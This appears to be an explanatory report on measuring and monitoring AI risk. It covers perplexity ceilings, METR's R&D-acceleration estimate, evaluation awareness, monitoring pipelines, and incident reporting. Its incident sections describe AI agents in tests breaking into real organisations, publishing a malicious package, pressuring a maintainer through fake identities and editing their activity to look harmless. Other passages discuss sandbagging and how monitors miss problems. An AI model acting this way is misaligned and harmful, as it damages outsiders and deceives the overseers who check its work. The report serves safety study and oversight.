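OpenAI's test text is a fixed snapshot of its own code, which it keeps out of training (Hindustan Times, *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*). The third column below converts Pachocki's values into the geometric mean probability that the model assigned to the correct token, assuming OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual.

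| Log-perplexity | Model | Average probability of the correct token | Abilities Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 | GPT-3.5 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 | GPT-4 | 40% | Productive chain-of-thought reasoning |
| About 0.76 | A later, unnamed model | 47% | Solving open problems in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | Expected | About 50% | Unknown |

Small changes in these numbers accompany large changes in ability. OpenAI gave its models unsolved mathematical problems for more than a year before it upgraded to the model at 0.76, which solved one after another. Pachocki thinks something similar could happen in deep learning research as soon as 2027. AI would then find ways to improve pretraining, and the resulting models would be better at finding more. He expects AI to help with safety research too, but not fast enough to keep up with these improvements.

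To address this, he proposes a milestone-based limit. It is a ceiling on capability, and therefore a floor on log-perplexity, and developers would combine it with other measurements. His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which check the reasoning a model writes out. Once developers had reached the first milestone, they would set the next limit. He also wants shared norms to be in place by the time anyone first uses a model in the 0.68 to 0.70 window. These would cover how to evaluate the model and how to attack the developer's argument that it is safe. PYMNTS, a business news site, points out that he named no first limit and no date.

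### Objections to the ceiling

Pachocki himself lists four weaknesses of log-perplexity. Developers use different test sets and training data, so their scores are hard to compare. Log-perplexity does not correspond directly to any task that people care about. It misses advances made after pretraining, especially chain-of-thought reasoning. Nobody knows how low it can go, because some of any text is unpredictable.

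The first is partly arithmetic, because the score is an average per token and models cut text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a 1,000-byte file equally well, with a total error of 200 nats. If one cuts the file into 250 tokens and the other into 200, their log-perplexities are 0.80 and 1.00. Taylor and McCoy designed their Weighted Perplexity Benchmark to correct for this. Marin, an open project for training language models, instead divides each model's error by the number of bytes in the text and reports bits per byte, which would be about 0.29 for both models.

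Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, suggested bits per byte in his response to OpenAI. He supported the initiative and published a value of 0.819 for Microsoft's MAI-2 Base, which he said was close to the value for GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. The comparison was possible because Microsoft uses OpenAI's tokenizer and OpenAI let it use the test set. Suleyman called that a special case and said the industry would need other test sets. With a shared test set, a developer could also lower its score by training on the test data, without improving its model, or avoid training on similar material to stay within a limit.

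The omission of post-training looks more serious to me than the problem of comparison. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, observes that OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. In those years OpenAI's models learned to reason at length and became far more capable. A ceiling on log-perplexity alone would have permitted nearly all of that progress. Under a future ceiling, developers could stop improving pretraining and spend their money on reinforcement learning instead.

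Google DeepMind researchers objected that low perplexity does not prove accuracy, PYMNTS reports. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows mathematically that a more confident model can have lower perplexity than a more accurate one. Suppose two models answer yes-or-no questions. One is right 90% of the time but gives its answers a probability of only 60%, so its log-perplexity is 0.55. The other is right 80% of the time and gives its answers a probability of 80%, so it gets a better score of 0.50 despite making twice as many mistakes.

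How people should interpret any limit depends on the floor, which is unknown. If the unpredictable part of OpenAI's code contributes 0.60, going from 0.76 to 0.69 removes 44% of the error that a model could still remove. If it contributes only 0.30, the same step removes 15%. Pachocki expects smaller gains to correspond to larger leaps in intelligence as models approach the floor, so steps of the same size on the scale would not increase danger by the same amount.

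Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies existential risk, suspects that the graph's shape is partly an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI acknowledges that its test set is small. OpenAI also changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the graph may not correct for this.

Even so, several critics of the metric welcomed its publication. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus was unsure whether perplexity was the right basis for setting limits but thought it much better than counting computing power, because developers are learning to get more out of the same computers. Ajeya Cotra, also of METR, called perplexity a natural metric to track. Anthropic has not published equivalent figures and has said it prefers capability evaluations, although Mowshowitz notes that securities law may restrict what the company can release soon after its stock market listing.

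Log-perplexity seems most useful for deciding when to examine a model more closely. A sharp fall during pretraining would give a developer reason to expect surprises and to widen its tests before anyone uses the model.

### Is AI speeding up AI research?

Pachocki fears a future avalanche in deep learning, but researchers can already look for signs that AI is speeding up AI development. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside attempt. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use, and METR took no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

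METR's main evidence is a comparison of how fast Anthropic's combined benchmark score rose before and after October 2025. Anthropic calculates this score from many benchmark results, using its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimated that the score rose 1.9 times as fast in the later period, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true multiple could be nearer 1.3 or 3.

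The estimate depends on the method. Bot Mutiny reports 1.1 to 2.9 across alternative analyses, and 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Anthropic's earlier progress may look slower than it was, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. METR also warned that its index covers easily checked tasks and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, both of which would exaggerate the acceleration (Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026)).

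METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, by Luisa Rodriguez, summarises the argument that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started it but cannot explain why it lasted. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. If that means 80% of the extra speed, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one (1 + 0.8 × 0.9).

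In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, compared with less than 1% in February. Anthropic's own models made the ratings. This share does not translate directly into speed. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. But people also use Claude in the work they lead themselves, and Anthropic's staff told METR that most of the acceleration came from this kind of assistance. METR's slope includes the effect of that help, along with everything else that changed at the company. Anthropic's share measures how much of the work people have handed over, which the slope cannot show.

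Staff estimates were much higher. In informal polls, users of Anthropic's best internal model said AI made them about 12 times as productive, twice the figure from a few months earlier (The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*). This is compatible with METR's result. If AI made 55% of the work 12 times as fast and left the rest unchanged, the work as a whole would go about twice as fast. The remaining 45% might be waiting for experiments to finish.

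METR nevertheless treats such polls as very weak evidence, with good reason. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* describes METR's 2025 trial, in which 16 experienced developers completed 246 tasks, with AI allowed on a random selection of them. The developers believed that AI had made them 20% faster, but it had made them 19% slower. The tools are now much better, so the slowdown may not have lasted, but the trial still shows how badly people can judge their own speed. In METR's May 2026 survey, respondents reported a median threefold gain in speed but only a 1.4-fold to twofold gain in the value of their work.

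Anthropic's own estimates show how hard it is to read this signal in time. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research but "not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), its private estimate was just below 2, and METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private figures. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, a doubling of the pace of progress due to AI.

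On 10 November Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold, citing its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones (Zinner 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). This is a sensible way to use a slow signal, because a trend becomes clear only after several models, and by then the company has already used each of them to work on the next.

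Outsiders would have seen the change even later, because METR's estimate included three unreleased models, and without the newest ones the figure was about 1.7 (Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). That risk is real, but the redactions also mean that the public has to trust METR's judgement, on which METR's own staff partly disagreed (NDTV, *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*).

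### Can anyone foresee a sudden jump?

These measurements would be more useful if people could predict which abilities will come next. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, said in response to OpenAI's graph that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which values on the graph.

Developers can predict a model's overall prediction error fairly well. In its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI reports that it forecast GPT-4's final error from training runs that used up to 10,000 times less computing power. Particular abilities are harder to predict. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collects tasks on which small models did no better than chance and large ones suddenly succeeded. It calls an ability *emergent* if extrapolating from smaller models would not have predicted it.

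Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these jumps came from how researchers scored the tasks. Suppose an answer has 20 tokens and counts only if every one is right. A model that gets each token right 80% of the time answers about 1% of questions correctly. At 90% it answers 12%, at 95% 36%, and at 99% 82%. The score rises sharply even though the underlying skill improves gradually. Much of the apparent suddenness disappeared when the scoring gave credit for partly correct answers.

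Evaluators can therefore sometimes see a jump coming by using a finer measure, as AISI did by counting steps. The jump can still be dangerous. A cyberattack that fails at step 31 may do little damage, so the all-or-nothing score is often the better guide to harm.

The argument also has not explained away every jump. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) found that performance on some tasks stayed at chance until pretraining error fell below a particular value, even with smoother scores. Their result supports Pachocki's choice of metric, but they found those values from models that had already passed them, so it does not help predict what will appear at 0.69.

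Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) had more success with forecasting in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*. They found that giving weaker models extra training on a task made the ability appear earlier. In some cases, they could use this to predict when the ability would appear in ordinary models trained with up to four times as much computing power. The method works only for tasks that someone has thought to test.

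Ecologists and climate scientists have a method that doesn't require knowing what is coming. Some systems, such as a clear lake that can turn murky, recover more and more slowly from small disturbances as they approach a tipping point. Scientists call this *critical slowing down*. In the simplest model, each measurement keeps a fraction *a* of the previous departure from normal and adds a random shock:

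*x*ₜ₊₁ = *a* *x*ₜ + shock

When recovery is fast, *a* is small. As recovery slows, *a* approaches 1, and both autocorrelation and variance rise. Autocorrelation, the resemblance between one measurement and the next, equals *a* in this model. Variance, the spread of the measurements, equals the variance of the shocks divided by 1 − *a*². If *a* goes from 0.5 to 0.9, the variance of the measurements roughly quadruples, even though the shocks are no larger.

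Carpenter, Cole and colleagues (2011) tested this on a whole lake in Michigan by gradually adding largemouth bass, a predator, until the food web changed. *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* reports signals more than a year before the change was complete. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2023) used the same method to predict a collapse of the Atlantic's overturning circulation around the middle of this century, but other climate scientists questioned whether the data and assumptions could support a date. A large random shock can also move a system into a different state without any slowing down beforehand. Boettiger and Hastings (2012) showed that researchers who study only systems that collapsed will overestimate how reliable the signals are.

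Nobody appears to have shown that rising variance or autocorrelation precedes a jump in a frontier model's dangerous abilities. One reason to doubt that it would is that the theory describes a system that keeps returning to a resting state, while a model in training is supposed to keep changing. Developers also release only a few models a year, which provides far too few measurements to estimate these statistics.

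Some work on small models is more encouraging. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) analysed a small network that learned modular arithmetic and seemed to switch suddenly from memorising examples to solving new ones. The mechanism for the general solution had been forming gradually inside the network before the test score improved. But they could measure its growth only because they had worked out what the mechanism was, and nobody can yet do that for an unknown ability in a frontier model.

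For now, developers can foresee some jumps in abilities they already test, but only a short way ahead, and they have no general way to predict other jumps. Even informed forecasts of the pace of progress have been too low. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, according to Mowshowitz.

### Models that recognise a test

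All capability evaluations assume that the model is trying to perform well. Models now more often recognise that they are being tested, which researchers call *evaluation awareness*, and Bengio and colleagues add that models also more often exploit loopholes in tests. Both trends make the assumption less certain.

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) showed models 1,000 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92. Models have become much more capable since then.

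Recognising a test matters only if the model behaves differently as a result. Models can deliberately underperform, or *sandbag*. *AI Sandbagging* (van der Weij, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) showed that models can be instructed or trained to do badly on questions about dangerous knowledge while doing normally on others. In tests by Apollo Research the same year, Claude 3.5 Sonnet underperformed without being told to, giving wrong answers in arithmetic after reading that high scores would lead its developers to remove the skill. These situations were artificial, and they don't show how often frontier models sandbag in ordinary evaluations.

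Passing a safety test is less reassuring if dangerous models can recognise the test and hold back. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of being dangerous before testing, and the test clears 95% of safe models and 20% of dangerous ones. If the model passes, the chance that it is dangerous falls to 2.3%. If half of all dangerous models would recognise the test and hold back enough to pass, the test clears 60% of dangerous models, and a pass leaves the chance at 6.6%. If every dangerous model would do so, a pass leaves the chance at 10.5%, slightly higher than before the test, and gives evaluators no reassurance.

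A model that hides its abilities mostly undermines tests meant to rule an ability out. It cannot complete a 32-step network takeover without the skill to do so unless it finds a loophole in the test, so a high score is still informative once evaluators have checked for cheating. They can rely on a low score only to the extent that they have grounds for thinking the model tried. Log-perplexity is probably less vulnerable to this problem, because developers can measure it from a base model's predictions before they train the model to pursue goals.

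Evaluators can recover some of the lost information. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation with Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password. Training on a few high-quality demonstrations was often enough to restore the ability without the password. Such training is therefore a useful check on a low score, but it needs somebody who can demonstrate the task or at least recognise a good answer. Meeting that requirement will be hard for abilities beyond those of human experts. Pachocki also expects evaluation awareness to increase further in the 0.68 to 0.70 window.

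## Warning signs in how systems behave and are used

After a capability evaluation, a model may spend months in further training and in use by the company and its customers. During that time, developers can monitor it for signs that it is acting outside its instructions or that somebody is using it to do harm.

The most basic records are what people ask a model and what it answers. Developers check both with classifiers, which are small models trained to sort text into categories, and can block a request for malware, for instance. An agent also leaves a record of the commands it runs, the files it opens and the websites it contacts. Actions that look harmless one at a time can add up to a breach, so it helps to read them in sequence. In July 2026 OpenAI described a monitor that does this for its agents and can pause a session so the user can decide whether to continue.

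Written reasoning can give an earlier signal, because a model may write down a plan before carrying it out. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that monitoring this reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. Developers can also inspect activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it produces each token. A classifier can learn which patterns tend to accompany a behaviour, such as an attempted intrusion, and can flag them even when the text doesn't mention it.

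Some misuse is visible only across many sessions or accounts. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude against about thirty organisations. The attackers had split the work into small tasks that looked innocent in isolation. To find such a campaign, investigators need some idea of what to look for. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) reports that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems.

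### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

OpenAI expanded its monitoring after its agents broke into Hugging Face. It had previously concentrated on internal use of frontier models and on its main reinforcement learning runs, so some training and testing with tools went unmonitored. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes the new procedure:

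1. Classifiers read the model's activations at every token it produces and pass on anything that might be a problem.
2. Automated investigators examine what the classifiers pass on, using more computing power at each stage. They read the tool actions, any available reasoning and the full sequence of activity, looking for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards.
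3. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system surfacing a concern. If a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams.
4. If those teams cannot establish conclusively within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

The stages are there to keep the number of false alarms manageable. Suppose a company monitors a million harmless runs a day and its classifiers wrongly flag 1% of them. Staff would have to review 10,000 false alarms a day. If automated investigators correctly cleared 99% of those, staff would have only 100 to review. But the investigators never see what the classifiers miss, so the first stage has to be sensitive, even if that means many false flags.

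The rule covers all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. On 7 August OpenAI determined that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities, and it then extended monitoring to every use of Astra with tools. It estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the monitored inference compute (the computing power used to run the models), though the figure varies widely between workloads. The company did not say what share of its total compute that is, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. If it monitored half of its inference, its overall inference compute would increase by about 10%.

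The fourth step is precautionary in the sense of the Wingspread Statement because it puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue. Without such a default, staff who are unsure can keep investigating while the agent keeps working. But the default is only as strict as the staff's idea of a conclusive answer. Anthropic reports in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that, in a related process, human reviewers sometimes dismissed valid warnings about flawed training environments as false positives, so those environments stayed in use longer than they should have.

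Detection reduces risk only if somebody acts before the harm is done. If a monitor detects 90% of dangerous episodes and staff stop half of those in time, the company prevents 45%. Raising detection to 99% would increase that to 49.5%, while keeping the original monitor and stopping 80% of the detected episodes in time would increase it to 72%. A company in that position would prevent more episodes by making faster decisions than by improving its monitor.

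OpenAI's two half-hour periods total an hour, and the first starts only after the monitoring system flags the problem. An hour is short compared with the days or weeks of a training run, but some attacks take less time than that.

### Anthropic's three breached organisations

On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic began searching its own records for similar incidents. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026), published on 30 July, reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. In six of them, Claude had gained unauthorised access to real systems belonging to three organisations.

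The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Claude's instructions described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but the internet was available because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular.

In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target. It extracted credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, Python's public software registry. The package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, whose credentials the model then used. In the sixth run, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but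 stopped after concluding that the target was real.

A response procedure that used its full hour would have been too slow to prevent the download of users' email addresses, and possibly too slow to prevent the deletion of a user's account. Anthropic later published a timeline of one Opus 4.7 run, which contained 2,074 actions. Claude began the download about 25 actions after finding the real company and deleted the account about 95 actions after finding it. The runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours. At an even pace, the download would have started 7 to 25 minutes after Claude found the company, and the deletion would have happened 27 to 93 minutes after Claude found it.

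Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on the day the review began and paused higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. Its main technical response was a classifier that acts faster than OpenAI's procedure. When a model aggressively probes its test environment or unexpectedly gains internet access, the classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human. Anthropic can make the classifier sensitive because a false alarm interrupts only one test.

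Anthropic also asked outside testers to keep tests off the internet by default, check that each task is solvable, and monitor runs as they happen. It asked them to write prompts that give instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of making claims about the environment that may be false.

The first account of the incidents was incomplete. While gathering transcripts for METR in August, Anthropic found that its search had missed some runs, one of which contained a fourth incident, from January. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the review found no other case of similar severity.

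Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, largely because Claude kept describing the internet as simulated in its written reasoning. Anthropic now says it relied too heavily on what Claude wrote, and it identifies two forms of misalignment: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify continuing, and recklessness in pursuit of a task.

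Experiments support the revision. Anthropic's researchers re-ran Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript with clearer evidence that its surroundings were real. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm more often, but its behavior changed little until the evidence was unambiguous. Adding a record showing that the business was genuine made little difference to Opus 4.7, which acted against the real company in about 69% of re-runs without the record and about 67% with it. A notice that access was not permitted cut the rate to about 23%, and a direct prohibition from the operator cut it to zero.

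Anthropic had earlier described milder forms of biased reasoning and recklessness in the documents it publishes with its models, but its checks before release gave no warning of misalignment this severe. In the January incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abandon the task, but a faulty command kept the test running. The model tried to give up seven more times and broke into third-party systems between those attempts. An alert for repeated attempts to quit would have pointed staff to the broken test about seven months before they found it.

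### AISI's live-internet runs

AISI found its own incident in the same week by watching network traffic. On 28 July its security team noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. AISI's *Incident Report* says that staff ended every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. The behaviour had begun on 25 July, three days before the team noticed it.

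AISI ran seven models on two simulated networks, 122 times in all, to compare the networks. In 10 of these runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, spread across 9 of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in 1 of its 35 runs (3%).

In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project. It created false identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting the code, and when someone publicly challenged the submission, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm. AISI also says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented a worse outcome.

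These percentages are weak evidence about ordinary use, because AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that it had to go beyond the intended scope to solve the task, although other agents misbehaved even when they had what they needed. The runs also weren't independent, because one agent left public instructions and accounts that later agents found and used. AISI cannot yet say when the agents recognised that they were acting in the real world.

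Even so, the two cases together are a stronger signal than either alone, because two organisations with different test designs saw the same model take harmful actions against outsiders to complete an exercise. In Anthropic's tests, the model had been told it had no internet access, which partly excuses its actions. That excuse doesn't apply to AISI's tests, where the agents were deliberately given access.

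AISI is adding network controls and live monitoring to its cyber tests, checking that each task can be solved as intended, and auditing past evaluations. Anthropic built simulated versions of the scenarios and made them a standard part of testing before release. In a simulated capture-the-flag exercise, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is cautious about these figures because the models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly in this case, that the environment was simulated.

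### Scoring the conditions for loss of control

Single incidents don't show how close a system is to escaping human control altogether. By the time anyone could observe that directly, it might be too late to reverse. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, therefore try to measure the conditions for it. They borrow from theories of crime that explain harmful conduct by motivation, capability and weak control acting together, and divide the risk into three factors with 13 aspects:

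- Misaligned motive: curiosity beyond the assigned task, self-preservation, power-seeking, bias in favour of AI, and sycophancy (seeking approval at the expense of truth or safety).
- Harm-enabling capability: autonomy, cyber skills, and knowledge relevant to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear harm.
- Monitoring evasion: situational awareness, deliberate underperformance, deception, persuasion and sabotage.

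They measure these aspects with 29 tasks and combine the results into a score for each factor, then multiply the three:

Loss-of-control score = motive × capability × evasion

A model with scores of 0.4, 0.7 and 0.4 would get a combined score of 0.11. Multiplying the scores treats all three conditions as necessary, so a model with no capacity to evade monitoring would score zero however capable it was. The tested systems scored between 0.06 and 0.17.

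Huang and colleagues tested whether the score predicts failure by putting 13 models through 400 simulated cases. These covered 20 scenarios, such as hiding a forbidden copy of a file or persuading another agent to share its access. A case counted as a failure only if the model achieved the harmful goal and a separate monitoring model, GPT-4.1, did not catch it. Models with higher scores failed more often, with a correlation of 0.84, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. Across individual model-scenario pairs, the correlation was 0.57.

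The first figure is high but imprecise. By the standard formula, a correlation of 0.84 among 13 models is compatible with a true value from about 0.54 to 0.95, and several of the models are closely related and come from one developer. The second figure means the score accounts for about a third of the variation in failure rates from case to case. The score might help a developer choose which models to examine first, but it is a poor guide to what a given model will do in a given situation.

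Part of the relationship also comes from the study's design, because Huang and colleagues built each scenario around one aspect from each factor, and they use the same aspects to compute the score. In some of the published examples, the instructions push the model towards the harmful act, so a failure may reflect instruction-following as much as a motive of the model's own. The study also compares models at a single point in time and has not followed a series of models to show that the score rises before a real failure.

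Some of the detailed results may be more useful than the total. Most models were good at recognising their situation (an average of 0.71) but much less inclined to underperform deliberately (0.18) or sabotage controls (0.21). A rise in either of the last two would be worrying even if capability stayed level, but the total could hide it. If a factor is the average of its five aspects, a model with 0.9 on sabotage and zero on the other four would score only 0.18 for evasion.

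Huang and colleagues also used the scores to choose remedies for one model, Qwen3.5-27B. Extra training aimed at its worst motives cut its failure rate from 32% to 25% with little loss of general ability. Telling the monitor which kinds of evasion to expect cut the rate to 30% when used alone, and combining the two remedies cut it to 22%. The remaining failure rate suggests that diagnosing a weakness is easier than fixing it.

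They acknowledge that multiplying the factors ignores interactions between them, that contained simulations may not resemble a real loss of control, and that their tasks will need to be updated as new systems appear. The newest models in the study, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, are older than those in the July incidents.

### When monitors stop seeing

A fall in the number of alerts can mean that a model has become safer, or that the monitor is missing more problems. Monitors tend to lose accuracy when the model they monitor changes, because a classifier trained on one model's activations may not work on the next. If a monitor's detection rate fell from 95% to 70%, it would miss six times as many problems while producing about a quarter fewer correct alerts. Staff can tell which has happened by regularly testing the monitor on cases where they already know whether there is a problem.

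Anthropic tested its monitors on transcripts of its own incidents. Its new live blocking monitors caught the behaviour reliably. Monitors that read the written reasoning afterwards caught every incident except the one involving Mythos 5, where they accepted the model's mistaken reasoning that the environment was simulated and nobody was being harmed. They therefore added no protection in that case.

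Written reasoning may also become less informative over time. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues warn that it may not remain useful under new training procedures, different data or continued scaling, and they propose tests to track this. If developers reward or penalise a model for the content of its reasoning, they can teach it to write acceptable reasoning whatever it goes on to do. Pachocki told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI designs its training to minimise the chance of this. Anthropic also tries to avoid it, but found in spring 2026 that it had accidentally used the reasoning when rewarding or penalising models in a fraction of its training runs.

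Sometimes a monitor fails simply because nobody has switched it on. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's classifiers against biological weapons did not run on its contractors' conversations with its models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The classifiers could not produce warnings about those conversations, however accurate they were. A company that publishes a monitor's accuracy should therefore also publish how much of the company's activity the monitor covers.

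### Incident databases and mandatory reports

Outside observers depend on what AI companies notice and disclose. Public incident databases collect such cases, mostly from the news. The OECD, an organisation of mainly wealthy countries, runs one that separates incidents, in which an AI system has contributed to harm, from hazards, in which it plausibly could have. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) is a typical entry, with an AI-written summary and an explanation of the label. It dates the breaches to between April and July, because Anthropic had not yet disclosed the one from January.

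Databases like this are broad and open to anyone, so researchers can use them to spot kinds of failure that recur across companies. But they are a poor basis for estimating how common those failures are, because they rarely record how often people used a system without trouble. If the number of entries doubles while use triples, the number of entries per use falls by a third. AISI's 10 runs are easier to interpret because AISI also published the other 112.

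Mandatory reports can reveal cases that no journalist has heard of and technical detail that a company would not publish. Deciding what companies must report is difficult. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of frontier models 15 days from discovery to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Its definition mostly requires actual injury or catastrophic harm, though some cases in which a model deceives its own developer count without such harm. The European Union's AI Act also requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, which it defines by harm such as death or the disruption of critical infrastructure.

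These definitions keep the number of reports low, but they exclude most near misses, which are the early signals. AISI published its incident voluntarily, since nobody was injured and a developer's reporting duty doesn't cover a government tester. A lower threshold would capture more such cases but also bring many trivial reports, so regulators might ask for a short notice of a near miss and a full investigation only of serious ones.

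Reporting laws don't help if the company hasn't noticed the event. The Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, pointed out in a letter to Anthropic that the earliest incident then known had gone undetected for roughly three months, and that nothing in the company's answers suggested its own systems would have caught it. The two victims that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed either. If the deadline for reporting starts at discovery, a company can benefit from not looking, because one that searches its records and finds an incident may then have to answer questions from Congress.

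Outside reviewers can reduce this problem if they see the underlying records. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. For its separate investigation of the four breaches, METR has access to transcripts and staff, who may share confidential information.

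Voluntary disclosure had the largest effect in July. Anthropic searched its transcripts because OpenAI had published an account of the Hugging Face attack, and found breaches that its routine monitoring and at least two of the victims had missed. A reporting system could prompt such searches by sending each new case to other developers and asking them to check their records for similar ones.

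## Where to set the trigger

A company that waits for an alarming result before deciding how to respond has to decide when it has the most to lose by stopping. Many developers try to avoid this by making *if-then commitments*, which are promises made in advance to have certain safeguards in place, or halt, if a model reaches a certain level of capability. Holden Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) gives the example of a model that can walk a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction. The developer must make sure that customers can't easily get that help, and if it can't do so in time, it must delay the model.

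Karnofsky thinks such commitments can appeal to people who disagree about how near the danger is, because anyone who expects no model to reach the level for decades gives up little by agreeing to the response. At least 12 AI companies had published safety frameworks by November 2025, more than double the number at the start of the year, according to an update to the *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025).

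### Pairing risks with controls

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Siméon Campos, Henry Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) adapts a stricter form of the idea from established risk management. A *key risk indicator* measures how dangerous a model could be, such as its success rate at breaking into test systems. A *key control indicator* measures how well the safeguards work, such as the share of harmful requests they block. The company decides how much risk it will tolerate, then works out what value the control indicator must have once the risk indicator reaches a given level.

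Suppose criminals would make 1,000 serious attempts a year to use a model for break-ins, and the company will tolerate one success a year. If the model is good enough to succeed in 10% of attempts, the safeguards have to stop 99% of the attacks that would otherwise work. If the next model succeeds in 50% of attempts, they have to stop 99.8%. If the company kept its old safeguards, which stop 99%, five attacks a year would succeed.

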